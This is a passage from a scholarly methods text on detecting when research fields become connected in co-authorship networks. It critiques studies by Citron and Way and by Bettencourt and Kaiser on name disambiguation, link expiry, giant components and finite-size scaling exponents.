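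Citron and Way sorted the 50 co-authorship networks by how far each had got through the stages that Lee, Goh and colleagues saw in network science. A network with a giant component counted as dense if the average number of steps between the component's members had begun to fall, and as tree-like if that average was still rising. In the main text, they count 22 dense networks, 17 tree-like ones and 9 with no giant component, which adds up to 48. The appendix lists every topic and has 11 networks with no giant component, which brings the total to 50.

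Four of those 11 were not really subjects. Three had about 60 papers each, and Citron and Way regard them as probable "junk topics". The fourth consisted of review articles, which the model grouped because reviews on any subject use words like "review" and "discuss". Topic models can also split a subject, and this one produced two topics on ultracold atoms and two on superconductivity. The model also keeps each topic's vocabulary fixed over time, so it is likely to miss early papers for the same reason a keyword search does.

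Citron and Way conclude that a large majority of the networks form a dense giant component, but by their own count 22 of 50 did, or 22 of 46 without the four that weren't subjects. They get a large majority only by also counting the tree-like networks. The networks did differ sharply from ones Citron and Way built from randomly chosen papers, but several lost their giant component when old links expired.

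### The same topics in a second database

Physicists in some areas post less on arXiv than those in others, so Citron and Way applied the same 50 topics to 660,000 condensed-matter papers from the same years in Web of Science, a commercial database of published research. The appendix gives a result for each topic in both databases, and the table below counts these results.

| Result on arXiv | Dense on Web of Science | Tree-like on Web of Science | No giant component on Web of Science | Total |
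|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 16 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| Tree-like | 7 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| No giant component | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 26 | 5 | 19 | 50 |

Citron and Way report in the main text that 27 topics behaved similarly in both databases, but in the appendix, 25 have the same result in both. By either count, only about half the topics had matching results.

Ten topics had a dense giant component only on Web of Science, and all ten had more papers there. The topic on electronic devices had 324 papers and no giant component on arXiv, but 5,375 papers and a dense one on Web of Science. Citron and Way describe the ten topics as experimental, and arXiv covers experimental work less well. Their description fits most of the topics, but the ten also include density functional theory, a calculation method, and the Mott–Hubbard model, which is theoretical.

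Fourteen topics had a weaker result on Web of Science, and twelve of these had fewer papers there. Citron and Way note that the database may file research on ultracold atoms under atomic physics and research on soft materials under fluids, which would leave it out of their sample. Bose–Einstein condensates, a state of matter in very cold gases, went from 1,020 papers and a dense network to 105 papers and no giant component. Complex networks went from 2,677 papers and a dense network to 731 papers and no giant component, although Lee, Goh and colleagues had already traced one in network science. The other two topics, spin glasses and mathematical physics, became less connected despite having slightly more papers on Web of Science, so the number of papers doesn't fully explain the weaker results.

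A field may seem to have no transition because the papers that would show it are missing. Citron and Way warn against concluding that such a field is not well established, and add that in some fields, different groups rarely collaborate.

### Reading lists and language models

A hand-picked reading list, such as a syllabus or a survey's bibliography, contains few papers that don't belong. But its compilers tend to choose papers they know, which are often much cited and written by people who also write with one another. Suppose 1,000 people have published in a field, of whom 120 belong to a connected set of well-known groups and the rest to small separate ones, so the largest component contains 12% of the authors. If a reading list has papers by 100 of the well-known authors and 20 of the others, that share could be as high as 83% on the list. Reading lists also tend to leave out approaches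 that led nowhere, even though the people who tried them were part of the field while it was forming.

A reading list can also make a field look less connected than it is. If the compiler picks one paper from each group, the list leaves out the later papers in which the groups worked together. Reading lists are more useful for testing a search, because an analyst can check what share of the listed papers the search finds.

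Another method is to run a broad keyword search and have a language model check each title and abstract against a written definition of the field. This removes irrelevant papers with little effort. But the model checks only the papers that the search returned, so it can raise precision but not recall. If the definition uses today's terms, the model may also reject early papers in the field that predate those terms. Someone still has to compare its decisions with human ones. Where experts agree as little as the nanoscientists did, that comparison can't show whether the model is right about the borderline papers.

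### A procedure

Since every method misses something, an analyst should draw the field's boundary in at least three ways and report a result only if it holds for all of them.

1. Write down what counts as a paper in the field before looking at any network.
2. Collect papers in three ways that use different information, such as keywords, citations to landmark papers and a topic model. Three versions of one keyword query would miss much the same papers. Use at least two databases, because a gap in one affects every search of it.
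3. Search for the subject's older names as well, and look through the reference lists of the earliest papers for still earlier ones.
4. Have two people independently judge a random sample from each collection. About 500 papers give a margin of error of about four percentage points on precision. Use a reading list that played no part in designing the searches to estimate recall.
5. Build a co-authorship network from each collection, with the same rules for authors and links, and find the largest component's share. Then remove 10%, 20% and 30% of the papers at random and measure it again. If the share collapses, the field is close enough to the threshold for missing papers to decide the result.
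6. Report a giant component only if all three collections have one. Report that there is none only if all three lack one and at least one search had high recall. Otherwise, give the three shares and call the result undetermined.

Many fields will come out as undetermined, since half of Citron and Way's topics changed category when only the database changed.

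## Turning papers into a network of authors

An analyst can build the co-authorship network mechanically from a list of papers, but the result depends on a few rules, such as how to decide whether two names belong to the same person and how long a link lasts. Some of these rules can create or destroy a giant component on their own.

### A network built by hand

Suppose six papers appear on a new topic, one a year, written by eight authors, A to H. We can find the components by starting with each author in a separate group, then going through the papers in date order and merging the groups that each paper's authors belong to.

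| Year | Authors of the paper | Authors so far | Links so far | Groups | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A, B | 2 | 1 | AB | 2 (100%) |
| 2011 | B, C | 3 | 2 | ABC | 3 (100%) |
| 2012 | D, E, F | 6 | 5 | ABC, DEF | 3 (50%) |
| 2013 | F, G | 7 | 6 | ABC, DEFG | 4 (57%) |
| 2014 | H | 8 | 6 | ABC, DEFG, H | 4 (50%) |
| 2015 | C, D | 8 | 7 | ABCDEFG, H | 7 (88%) |

After five papers, the largest component has four of the eight authors. The sixth paper adds one link and increases the component to seven authors. The largest component's share of authors starts at 100% because a single paper always connects its own authors.

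### Deciding who is the same person

Papers list authors by name, so the analyst has to work out which names refer to the same person. Suppose B is Jin Lee and G is Jae Lee. If the analyst identifies authors by first initial and surname, both become "J Lee", and the groups ABC and DEFG appear to be one group by 2014, before C and D have written their paper. The largest group then appears to contain six of seven authors (86%) instead of four of eight. This error has nearly the same effect as the paper by C and D in 2015.

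The opposite error, splitting one author into two, removes real bridges. Suppose the analyst uses names exactly as printed, and F signed the 2012 paper "Maria Silva" and the 2013 paper "M. Silva". F then appears as two people, one linked to D and E and the other to G. The largest component in 2015 has six of nine apparent authors (67%) instead of seven of eight.

Merging people usually does more damage than splitting them. Fegley and Torvik (2013) found this in *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?* by introducing both errors into data on biomedical papers and US patents. They explain that someone with several name variants typically has just two, while thousands of people can share a common name. The two halves of a split person also tend to work with the same people, so they often stay connected. If E had also been an author of the 2013 paper,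 splitting F would not have cut G off. But merging two strangers can join distant parts of the network.

Kim and Diesner (2015), in *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks*, measured this distortion using papers published in 2012. They took about 5,000 papers from leading journals in each of four areas, a similar number from one physics journal, and 3,752 from *PNAS*, a general science journal. They identified authors from full names, co-authors, affiliations and email addresses, and checked doubtful cases by hand. Then they rebuilt each network using initials to identify authors.

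| Papers | Largest component, people identified carefully | Surname and all initials | Surname and first initial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 24% | 49% |
| *PNAS* | 5% | 50% | 74% |
| Computer science | 10% | 37% | 47% |
| Nanoscience | 54% | 78% | 82% |
| Neuroscience | 61% | 75% | 86% |
| Physics | 67% | 78% | 82% |

In biology, using first initials barely changed the number of links and raised the mean degree only from 6.5 to 7.4, but the largest component grew from 178 people to about 10,600. Fegley and Torvik found the same pattern. Using first initials raised the giant component's share from 46% to 86% among patent inventors, but only from 95.5% to 98.3% in biomedicine, where nearly everyone was already connected. Merging therefore matters most in fragmented networks, which a test of whether a field has formed has to recognise.

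Bettencourt and Kaiser identified people by first initial and surname in their 2008 report. They accepted that this might merge different people because it avoided splitting one person across several spellings. Five of the nine fields in their 2015 paper have the same paper and author counts as in the report, so they probably used the same rule for those fields. Some of the giant components may therefore be partly an artifact of merged names. The rule doesn't always produce a giant component, since cold fusion, with 1,637 names, stayed fragmented. Longer lists contain more shared names, so the rule could have distorted the carbon nanotube network (25,464 names) much more. But cosmic strings formed a giant component with only 2,292 names, so the number of names can't fully explain why cold fusion didn't.

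Citron and Way tested how the name-matching rule affected their condensed-matter topics. They used full names in their main analysis, so "H. Eugene Stanley" and "H. E. Stanley" counted as two people, and then repeated it with first initials. With full names, the giant components were generally smaller and developed more slowly, but each topic formed largely the same kind of network. Their topics had at most about 2,700 papers each, and a narrow subject probably has fewer authors with the same name than a year of biology papers does. For a small field, the choice of rule may therefore affect the date of the transition more than whether there is one.

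These errors also affect some groups of authors more than others. In Kim and Diesner's computer science data, authors with Asian surnames made up 32% of all authors but 87% of those misidentified when authors were identified by first initials. Using full names does not fully solve this, because the data included two different people called Xiaoli Li.

### Identifiers

Researchers can register for an ORCID iD, a permanent number attached to a record they control. The system started in 2012 and had issued more than 25 million iDs by 2025, according to *AICID* (2026). Many authors still lack one. In Choi's transportation data, only 55.7% of author-paper pairs had an ORCID iD. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) reports that yearly coverage in four areas of biology has stayed above 50% only since 2010, and its analysis of authors leaves out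 earlier years. A network limited to people with ORCID iDs would miss many of an older field's first members.

OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, gives every author an identifier by comparing names, institutions, co-authors and any ORCID numbers. In September 2026, OpenAlex merged many duplicate profiles that shared an ORCID number, but it warns that it can still merge the profiles of two people whose numbers differ. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, measured the errors remaining in October by comparing OpenAlex with 30 universities' records of their own researchers' papers. OpenAlex had split 35.1% of the researchers across more than one identifier, compared with 19.6% for Dimensions, a rival database. Wrongly merged profiles were also common. In OpenAlex, 137,947 identifiers had more than 40 institutions each, which is implausible for one career, compared with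 4,166 in Dimensions.

Porter works for the company that makes Dimensions, but outside evidence also points to errors in OpenAlex. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) reports 87 scholars with several identifiers and 72 with none. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) describes a profile under the name Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications.

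Splitting one researcher's papers across several identifiers is a particular problem for young fields because it affects recent papers. Porter looked at papers that Dimensions had added over the previous year for researchers with reliable profiles. OpenAlex credited 79% of them to the same researcher as Dimensions did. About two-thirds of the rest were under identifiers that OpenAlex had created since November 2025. In a network built from these identifiers, an established researcher can look like a newcomer with no links to earlier co-authors.

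An analyst should therefore build the network three times, using full names, first initials and identifiers. Choi also made several thousand mergers of OpenAlex identifiers that shared an ORCID number. In every dataset, Kim and Diesner found more people than either way of using initials had suggested, so the three versions do not necessarily give upper and lower limits. If the versions disagree, the analyst should check by hand the authors whose removal would break up the largest component. In the example, "J Lee" is the only connection between two groups, so the analyst would need to look up just that name.

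### Long author lists

A paper with 50 authors links every pair of them, which makes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 links. Suppose that in 2014 B and F write a paper with 48 people who have never published on the topic. The largest component grows from four of eight authors to 55 of 56, and the mean degree rises from 1.5 to 44, even though B and F may never have spoken to each other.

Some analysts reduce the influence of large teams by giving each link less weight, for example 1/49 for a link from a 50-author paper. This helps measure how closely people work together, but it doesn't change who belongs to which component, because even a very weak link connects two people. To see whether the giant component depends on large-team papers, the analyst has to remove them.

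Kim and Diesner left out papers with 100 or more authors. Fegley and Torvik limited the biomedical data to 50 authors per paper and 100 co-authors per person. With these limits, the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two co-authors of the same person have also written together, fell from 0.265 to 0.073. Merging people by their initials then lowered it to about 0.02, so a limit on team size does not correct errors in names.

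No single limit suits every field, so it is better to calculate the largest-component share with no limit and then with limits of, say, 50, 20 and 10 authors per paper. The analyst must also decide whether to keep people who appear only on the removed papers. In the example, removing the 50-author paper and its 48 newcomers returns the share to 50%. If the newcomers stay in the network without links, the share falls to 7%. Removing them is better for testing whether the rest of the field is connected. In a small field, it's also worth removing each paper in turn, whatever its size.

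### How long a link lasts

An analyst can also remove any link that its two authors have not renewed within a fixed period, as Lee, Goh and colleagues did for network science. Suppose that period is five years and nobody in the eight-author example publishes after 2015. At the end of 2016, the links among A, B and C have expired, but C, D, E, F and G remain connected. A year later, the links among D, E and F have also expired, leaving only the pairs C–D and F–G. By the end of 2020 no links remain, but the cumulative network, which keeps every link, still has seven of its eight authors in one component.

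People who stop publishing affect the share too. The five connected authors at the end of 2016 are 63% of everyone who has ever published on the topic, but 83% of those who published in the previous five years. An analyst who wants to know whether a field is connected now should count only the recent authors, and should report how many there are, because a shrinking field can have a high share.

Citron and Way repeated their analysis with links that lasted two, five or ten years, and presented the results for four topics on arXiv.

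| Topic | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Permanent links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | Large component, but smaller | Close to permanent | Close to permanent | Dense |
| Magnetic materials | Large component, but smaller | Close to permanent | Close to permanent | Dense |
| Mott–Hubbard model | Slow to form, then breaks up | Slow to form, then breaks up | Sparse, tree-like | Tree-like |
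| Transport measurements | Broken up | Broken up | Broken up | Tree-like |

Citron and Way's main text and appendix differ slightly on the Mott–Hubbard model, a theory of electrons in solids. In the main text, a giant component forms and then starts to break up when links last two or five years, while in the appendix none forms in either case. For a fifth topic, the mechanical properties of materials, no giant component appeared even with permanent links.

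The two topics with dense networks kept their giant components, and the two with tree-like networks lost them. This makes sense because a single expired link can split a tree-like network in two. But four topics are too few to show how many of the 22 dense networks on arXiv would keep their giant components. Citron and Way conclude that permanent links matter for getting the numbers that suggest a transition, and that nobody knows which rule best matches how people enter and leave fields.

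Permanent links can show when a field first became connected, while expiring links can show whether it still is. Five years is a reasonable main limit for expiring links, since a two-year limit will remove many ongoing collaborations that are between papers. In a field less than five years old, however, limits of five and ten years remove no links, so only the two-year limit can make a difference.

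### Authors with one paper

Many studies drop authors who have only one paper on the topic. Dropping them never separates the people who remain, because a one-paper author's co-authors are all on the same paper and so are linked to each other. It also removes every group made up entirely of one-paper authors, so the largest component's share tends to rise. In the eight-author example, dropping them in 2015 leaves B, C, D and F in a chain, and the share rises from 88% to 100%.

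The effect can be large near the threshold. In the earlier calculation with five-author papers, when a fifth of authors had written a second paper, the giant component held 62% of all authors and 81% of those with two papers.

Some studies select authors far more strictly. *Mapping the MicroRNA Landscape of Cadmium Exposure* started with 1,234 author names, kept the 283 that appeared on at least two papers, and then mapped the 26 with the strongest links. Those 26 formed a single connected network, but we can infer little from this about the other 1,208. *Mapping traditional Chinese medicine-related complementary interventions for cerebral palsy rehabilitation* measured the complete network, which is the better practice.

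It is better to keep one-paper authors in the main result and report the share without them as a check. In a young field many of them are newcomers, and removing them hides the recruitment that the analyst may want to study. One good argument for dropping them is that some are duplicate identifiers for people who have other papers. Porter found that 56.3% of OpenAlex's author identifiers had only one journal article, compared with 16.7% in Dimensions.

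### Counting authors instead of years

Because fields grow at very different speeds, Bettencourt and Kaiser track a field's progress by the total number of people who have published in it rather than by its age. They compare this to how cosmologists mark stages in the universe's history by its size instead of its age.

Bettencourt and Kaiser's examples are nanotechnology and sustainability science. The number of new authors per year grew roughly exponentially in nanotechnology for most of the period, and even faster in sustainability science. When they plotted the number of links against the number of authors instead, both fields followed a simple power law, with a fit of R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence of a common pattern than it looks, because both totals can only go up in a cumulative network, and two totals that grow together usually fit a power law well.

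Plotting a network's growth against only the number of authors has drawbacks. If a field stops recruiting for ten years, the count doesn't change, so those years don't appear on the graph. A single 50-author paper can raise the count by almost 50 at once. Errors in names also distort it. In Kim and Diesner's data, using first initials cut the apparent number of authors by between 11% and 31%. An analyst also needs dates to tell whether a conference or a new technique came before the transition. The analyst should therefore store the month of each paper, as Citron and Way did, and plot the network's growth against both authors and time.

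## Finding the transition and measuring it

Once an analyst has a network that grows month by month, the next step is to find when it joined up. Bettencourt and Kaiser use four measures. Three should change together at the transition, so each is a check on the others. The fourth, the densification exponent, describes how the whole network grows.

### The four measures

The first measure is the largest-component share, which Bettencourt and Kaiser call P.

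The fluctuation measure, S, describes the authors outside the largest component. To calculate it, square the number of authors in each of the other components, add up the squares and divide by the number of authors in the field:

S = Σ s²n_s / N,

where n_s is the number of components with s authors, N is the number of authors in the field, and the sum leaves out the largest component. The squares appear because each of the s people in a component can reach s people, counting herself. A field of separate three-author teams has an S of about 3, whether there are 50 teams or 5,000.

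Path length is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two members of the largest component. The diameter is the longest of these shortest routes.

In the eight-author network of the previous section, the components in 2014 had four, three and one authors, so P = 4/8 = 0.5 and S = (3² + 1²)/8 = 1.25. When C and D wrote their paper in 2015, only H remained outside, so P rose to 7/8 = 0.875 and S fell to 1²/8 = 0.125. The same paper raised the average path length from 1.33 to 2.29, because A and G were now connected, but five steps apart. If A and G then wrote a paper together, P and S would not change, but the average path length would fall to 1.86.

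Researchers divide by different numbers when calculating S. In *Scaling and universality for percolation in random networks*, Cirigliano, Timár and Castellano (2024) divide by the number of points outside the largest component, which gives 2.5 for 2014 and 1 for 2015. Their S is the average size of the component that an author outside the largest one belongs to. Both versions peak near the transition, but Bettencourt and Kaiser's falls further afterwards because fewer and fewer authors remain outside the largest component. Analysts should state which version they used.

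The densification exponent, α, comes from fitting the formula

links = A × N^α

to a field's history, where A is a constant. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope α. Whenever the number of authors doubles, the mean degree grows by a factor of 2^(α−1). At α = 1.38 that is a rise of 30%, and at α = 1.05 it is 3.5%. At α = 1 the mean degree never changes.

An exponent above 1 does not show that a field is connected. Suppose 100 separate teams of three publish first, followed by 100 separate teams of six. The network grows from 300 authors and 300 links to 900 authors and 1,800 links, so the exponent is α = log 6 / log 3 ≈ 1.63, higher than in any field Bettencourt and Kaiser studied. But the largest component has only six people. In *Scale-free identity*, the three areas of social science with no giant component all had exponents above 1, although the paper treats a giant component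 as an inevitable result of such an exponent.

The exponent also depends on which years go into the fit. *Exploring the topology and dynamic growth properties of co-invention networks*, a study of people who share patents, reports 0.97 for 1999 to 2019 but values between 1.04 and 1.23 from 2000 onwards. Leaving out a single early year changed the result from no densification to densification.

### Why three signals should arrive together

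Early in a field, every component is small, so S is low. S climbs quickly as groups merge because it is calculated from the sum of their squared sizes. Merging two groups of ten raises their contribution to that sum from 200 to 400. Eventually one component becomes much larger than the rest and tends to absorb the larger outside groups first, since they have the most members who might write a paper with someone in it. Each group it absorbs is removed from the sum and added to P, so S falls as P rises. In a random graph, S is 10 at a mean degree of 0.9, peaks at the threshold of 1, and falls to about 1.1 at a mean degree of 1.5, where P is 58%.

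Path length peaks for a related reason. Groups usually join through a single paper, so the new giant component is a string of groups with long routes between its ends. Once it contains most of the field, new links between established authors mostly fall inside it and shorten those routes.

Lee and colleagues checked this in their simulation of a growing field by varying how often new groups appeared and how often people chose a co-author's co-author. P rose abruptly in the same range of settings where the average size of the outside groups peaked. Path length also peaked there, at least when new groups appeared often.

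A study of research on a skin disease, *Evolution of Cooperation Patterns in Psoriasis Research*, shows two of the signals in real data.

| Period | Authors | Mean degree | Largest-component share | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–1953 | 279 | 1.5 | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| 1954–1963 | 963 | 2.1 | 1.7% | 1.5 |
| 1964–1973 | 3,045 | 2.9 | 4.6% | 4.3 |
| 1974–1983 | 5,476 | 4.1 | 24.4% | 8.3 |
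| 1984–1993 | 8,634 | 5.2 | 50.4% | 8.1 |
| 1994–2003 | 11,705 | 7.1 | 58.7% | 6.2 |
| 2004–2013 | 24,858 | 11.0 | 73.0% | 5.3 |

Path length was highest in the two periods when the share rose fastest. The periods are about ten years long, so this dates the transition only to the 1970s or 1980s. By then, doctors had been publishing on psoriasis for at least thirty years.

The signals do not always match this closely. In network science, Lee and colleagues found that the groups outside the giant component became more unequal in size as the field grew, and some were large. New groups kept forming and growing before they joined the giant component, so we would not expect a clear fall in S. This fits the finding that the field stayed close to the threshold for years.

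Some fields have no transition to find because they were never scattered. In *The Evolution of the Peridynamics Community in Its First Quarter Century*, Dahal and Seleson (2026) followed peridynamics, a theory used to model how materials fracture, from its first paper in 2000. Until 2005, when the field had seven authors, all of them belonged to one component, so P started at 100%. It never fell below 44% and was about half in 2024, when the field had 3,195 authors and the second-largest component had 42. Path length fell from 2019 to 2021 and then rose again, rather than rising to a single peak and then falling. In recent years about 40% of newcomers joined the largest component directly, and many of the rest started new groups or joined small ones, which helps explain why P stayed near half.

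According to Bettencourt and Kaiser, P usually starts high and drops when rival groups appear. The search for a transition should begin after that drop. In peridynamics, P fell no lower than 44%, so the analyst can report that a giant component exists but not when it formed.

### Records that start too late

P may also rise because the database leaves out earlier papers. Barabási, Jeong and colleagues, in *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations*, analysed papers in mathematics and neuroscience from 1991 to 1998. In both subjects P rose and path length fell, as if the networks were going through a transition. But both subjects were long established, and people who had last worked together in 1989 looked unconnected in the data until a later paper linked them. Barabási and colleagues concluded that a giant component was reappearing in the data as records accumulated. In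 neuroscience P levelled off at about 90% after 1994.

They went further and argued that in most research fields nearly everyone belongs to one cluster from the very early stages. But their example was film actors, not a research field they had followed from its start. Network science, which Lee and colleagues did follow from its first month, began as separate groups. The warning about late records still holds.

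The same problem could affect Choi's transportation data, which start in 1967. P rose from 3.4% in 1975 to 67.4% in 2025, and Choi concludes that the subject has crossed the threshold of a mature community. Missing records could explain some of the early rise, but probably not all fifty years of it, since the gap in neuroscience closed within a few years. Choi attributes the recent part of the rise to machine-learning projects that span several institutions and to authors who now publish in both main groups of journals. The rise was too gradual to give a particular date for a transition.

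### Eight fields in 2009

The 2009 study by Bettencourt and colleagues measured densification, diameter and the size of the largest component in eight fields. The 2008 report is an earlier version of this study. The densification exponents were 1.38 for cosmological inflation, 1.36 for string theory, 1.21 for both quantum computing and cosmic strings, 1.17 for carbon nanotubes, 1.12 for prions, 1.05 for H5N1 influenza and 0.99 for cold fusion. The margins of error were 0.01 to 0.03, so cold fusion's exponent was indistinguishable from 1 and H5N1's was only just above it.

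Bettencourt and Kaiser interpret a low exponent as a lack of shared concepts, as in quantum computing before 1994–95. They grouped H5N1 research with cold fusion as topics without a significant rise in co-authors per author, and suggested that public alarm was driving H5N1 research more than new ideas were. In 2015, however, they listed H5N1 among the fields that had gone through the transition, and said it did so with only 18 authors.

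They also marked events on the graphs. In string theory, the largest component's share rose after the "first string revolution" of 1984, when the theory became much more popular among physicists. In prion research, it rose after Prusiner's 1982 work. Since they knew the history before they drew the graphs, the match supports their account only weakly.

The networks' diameters grew fast at first and then settled at 12 to 14 steps. The 2008 report defines diameter in one place as the longest of the shortest routes between authors and in another as their average length. These figures are more likely the longest routes, since the average was about seven steps in network science and never passed 8.3 in psoriasis research. None of the graphs is described as falling after its peak, so the third signal was missing from these fields. The longest route is a poor measure for detecting that signal, because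 one distant pair of authors can keep it high while most routes get shorter. Citron and Way used the average, which did fall after a peak in their 22 dense topics.

The report measured the largest component by its share of links instead of its share of authors. In the 2014 network, the largest component had four of the eight authors (50%) and four of the six links (67%). People who publish alone have no links, so they do not affect the share of links. The share of authors is the better measure because solitary authors are part of the field.

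### Nine fields in 2015

The 2015 study dropped cold fusion and added nanotechnology and sustainability science. Bettencourt and Kaiser gave each field a critical size, the number of authors it had at the transition, which ranged from 18 to 6,285. Their undated draft, *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, gives critical sizes for seven of the nine fields.

| Field | Densification exponent | Critical size, draft | Critical size, 2015 | Critical mean degree, from formula | Critical mean degree, measured |
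|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.38 | 121 | 114 | 1.09 | 1.65 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 79 | 915 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 5,605 | 1,460 | 1.93 | 3.72 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 5,054 | 6,285 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 | 171 | 2.36 | 2.85 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 178 | 228 | 1.75 | 2.16 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | not included | 157 | 4.39 | 4.01 |
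| Prions | 1.12 | 60 | 61 | 5.01 | 2.03 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | not included | 18 | 7.44 | 3.67 |

The fifth column is calculated from the densification formula, which gives a mean degree of 2 × A × N^(α−1). For string theory, A is 0.09 and the critical size is 915, so the critical mean degree is 2 × 0.09 × 915^0.36 ≈ 2.1. The value measured directly from the network is 2.00.

The formula matches other fields much less well. It gives two and a half times the measured value for prions, twice the value for H5N1 and about half for nanotechnology. Bettencourt and Kaiser say that the fitted line tends to underestimate links in small networks. That could account for the four fields where the formula's value is too low, but in the other five it is too high. The formula fits a field's whole history well because most of the data come from after the transition, so the good fit is little evidence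 about the transition itself.

The critical sizes are not very stable either. Between the draft and the 2015 paper, string theory's grew more than elevenfold and nanotechnology's fell by almost three-quarters. The numbers of papers and authors in both fields stayed the same, so the difference probably comes from how Bettencourt and Kaiser located the critical point. If two attempts on the same data can differ this much, a critical size needs a wide margin of error, and neither version gives one.

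In the smallest networks, a single paper can decide the result. A network of 18 authors with a mean degree of 3.67 has about 33 links, and one paper with nine authors produces 36 by itself.

### Finite-size scaling

Bettencourt and Kaiser claim more broadly that all nine fields go through the same transition. They tested this with finite-size scaling, a method physicists use to work out how an infinitely large system would behave by studying several small ones.

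Let τ be how far a field's mean degree is above its critical value, as a fraction of that value. In an infinite network, P would be zero up to the critical point and then rise in proportion to τ^β. As τ approached zero, S would grow as |τ|^(−γ), and the correlation length, which here means the size of the largest groups outside the main component, would grow as |τ|^(−ν). The critical exponents β, γ and ν describe the shape of the transition. If different systems have the same exponents, physicists call the transition universal.

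No group can be larger than the field, so the correlation length stops growing when it reaches about N, which happens when τ is about N^(−1/ν). Substituting this value into the other two formulas shows that, at the critical point, P should be proportional to N^(−β/ν) and S to N^(γ/ν). Fields with different critical sizes should then lie along a straight line when either P or S is plotted against N on logarithmic axes.

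Bettencourt and Kaiser fitted these lines to their nine fields and got P = 1.21 × N^(−0.46) and S = 1.69 × N^0.19. The first line gives a P at the critical point of about 32% for H5N1 (18 authors) and 2% for sustainability science (6,285 authors). The second gives a peak S of about 3 for H5N1, no higher than for a field of separate three-author teams. Even for string theory, the peak is only about 6. In a small field, S alone is not enough to identify a transition.

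They then rescaled each field's P, S and τ so that the nine curves should overlap if the transition is universal. The curves overlapped best at ν = 1.125, β = 0.50 and γ = 0.13.

In physics, the formula dν = γ + 2β relates these exponents to a system's dimension, d. Here it gives d = (0.13 + 2 × 0.50)/1.125 ≈ 1. A line has one dimension, so Bettencourt and Kaiser concluded that a field at its transition is like a chain of tight groups, each joined to the next by a few people.

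But d would come out at about 1 for almost any network, because they measured size as the number of authors, N. At the critical point, the largest few components have about P × N authors each, so S is about (P × N)²/N, or P² × N. If P shrinks as N^(−a), S has to grow as N^(1−2a). Here a is β/ν and 1 − 2a is γ/ν, so d = 2β/ν + γ/ν = 1. For networks whose size is a number of points, Cirigliano and colleagues give the formula as 2β + γ = ν, without d. (It fails for some networks in which a few points have a very large number of links.) A plain random graph, which is not a chain, has β = γ = 1 and ν = 3, so the 2015 calculation would give it a dimension of 1 as well.

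Direct evidence suggests that the network of a young field has branches. Lee and colleagues took the giant component of network science as it stood in February 2004 and covered it with boxes of varying width, measured in steps. In a chain, doubling the box width halves the number of boxes needed. In network science, doubling it cut the number by a factor of more than three, which corresponds to a dimension of about 1.7. This dimension is defined differently from the one in the exponent formula, but it is the relevant one for judging whether the network looks like a chain.

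### Is the transition universal?

The estimated exponents have changed with each version of the work.

| Quantity | 2008 report | Undated draft | 2015 paper | Plain random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 8 | 7 | 9 | |
| β (growth of P) | 0.35 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 1 |
| γ (growth of S) | not estimated | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 1 |
| ν (growth of correlation length) | not estimated | 1.21 ± 0.01 | 1.125 ± 0.10 | 3 |
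| β/ν from critical sizes (95% interval) | not estimated | 0.36 (0.27–0.44) | 0.46 (0.22–0.69) | 0.33 |
| γ/ν from critical sizes (95% interval) | not estimated | 0.31 (0.19–0.42) | 0.19 (0.12–0.25) | 0.33 |

The first value of β is not strictly comparable with the others because it describes the share of links. No such difference in what was measured explains the fall in γ from 0.35 to 0.13. The two estimates of γ are many margins of error apart even though seven of the nine fields are the same, so the margins clearly leave out the uncertainty about where each field's critical point is.

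The lines behind the last two rows of the table are fitted to one point per field, nine in total, and the 95% interval for β/ν runs from 0.22 to 0.69. The largest critical size is about 350 times the smallest, so the data are compatible with P at the critical point being anywhere from about a quarter to about a fifty-seventh as large in sustainability science as in H5N1.

Some of the points are also less reliable than others. H5N1 strongly affects the slope because it has by far the smallest critical size, but its list of papers, like the one for nanotubes, changed drastically between the 2008 report and the 2015 paper. Since nanotubes are part of nanotechnology, some papers probably count towards two of the nine points. Bettencourt and Kaiser present this overlap as a strength because it shows a field and its subfield behaving alike, but it also makes those two points less independent.

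The draft's results for the critical sizes are consistent with a plain random graph, in which both ratios are one-third. Bettencourt and Kaiser compared their value of 0.36 with a model in which newcomers join in ready-made groups. The model's expected value is 0.33 for groups of two and 0.5 for groups of three, so they took 0.36 as a sign of groups of two. The 2015 value of 0.46 is closer to the 0.5 expected for groups of three.

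The value of β is harder to reconcile with random graphs. In the networks that Cirigliano and colleagues analysed, β is 1 when links are spread fairly evenly and more than 1 when a few points have far more links than the rest, so it is never as low as 0.5. However, their theory assumes few closed triangles, and co-authorship networks have many.

A simpler possible explanation for the low value is that P cannot exceed 100%. It flattens as a field matures, so a fit that includes the flat part gives too small an exponent. In a plain random graph, P is 58.3% when the mean degree is 50% above the threshold and 79.7% when it is 100% above. Estimating β from those two points would give log(0.797/0.583)/log 2 ≈ 0.45, when the true value is 1. Bettencourt and Kaiser say that most of their fields show only "limited and noisy scaling" near the critical point. If so, data from further away probably have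 a large influence on the fit.

Co-authorship networks are also too small to measure the exponents reliably. Cirigliano and colleagues simulated networks whose exponents they already knew from theory. In the best-behaved case, the simulations matched the theory at around a million nodes. In networks with more unequally distributed links, the two still disagreed at the largest sizes tried, and they estimate that agreement would require networks several orders of magnitude larger. They could also average over a thousand runs for each network, whereas each scientific field forms only once.

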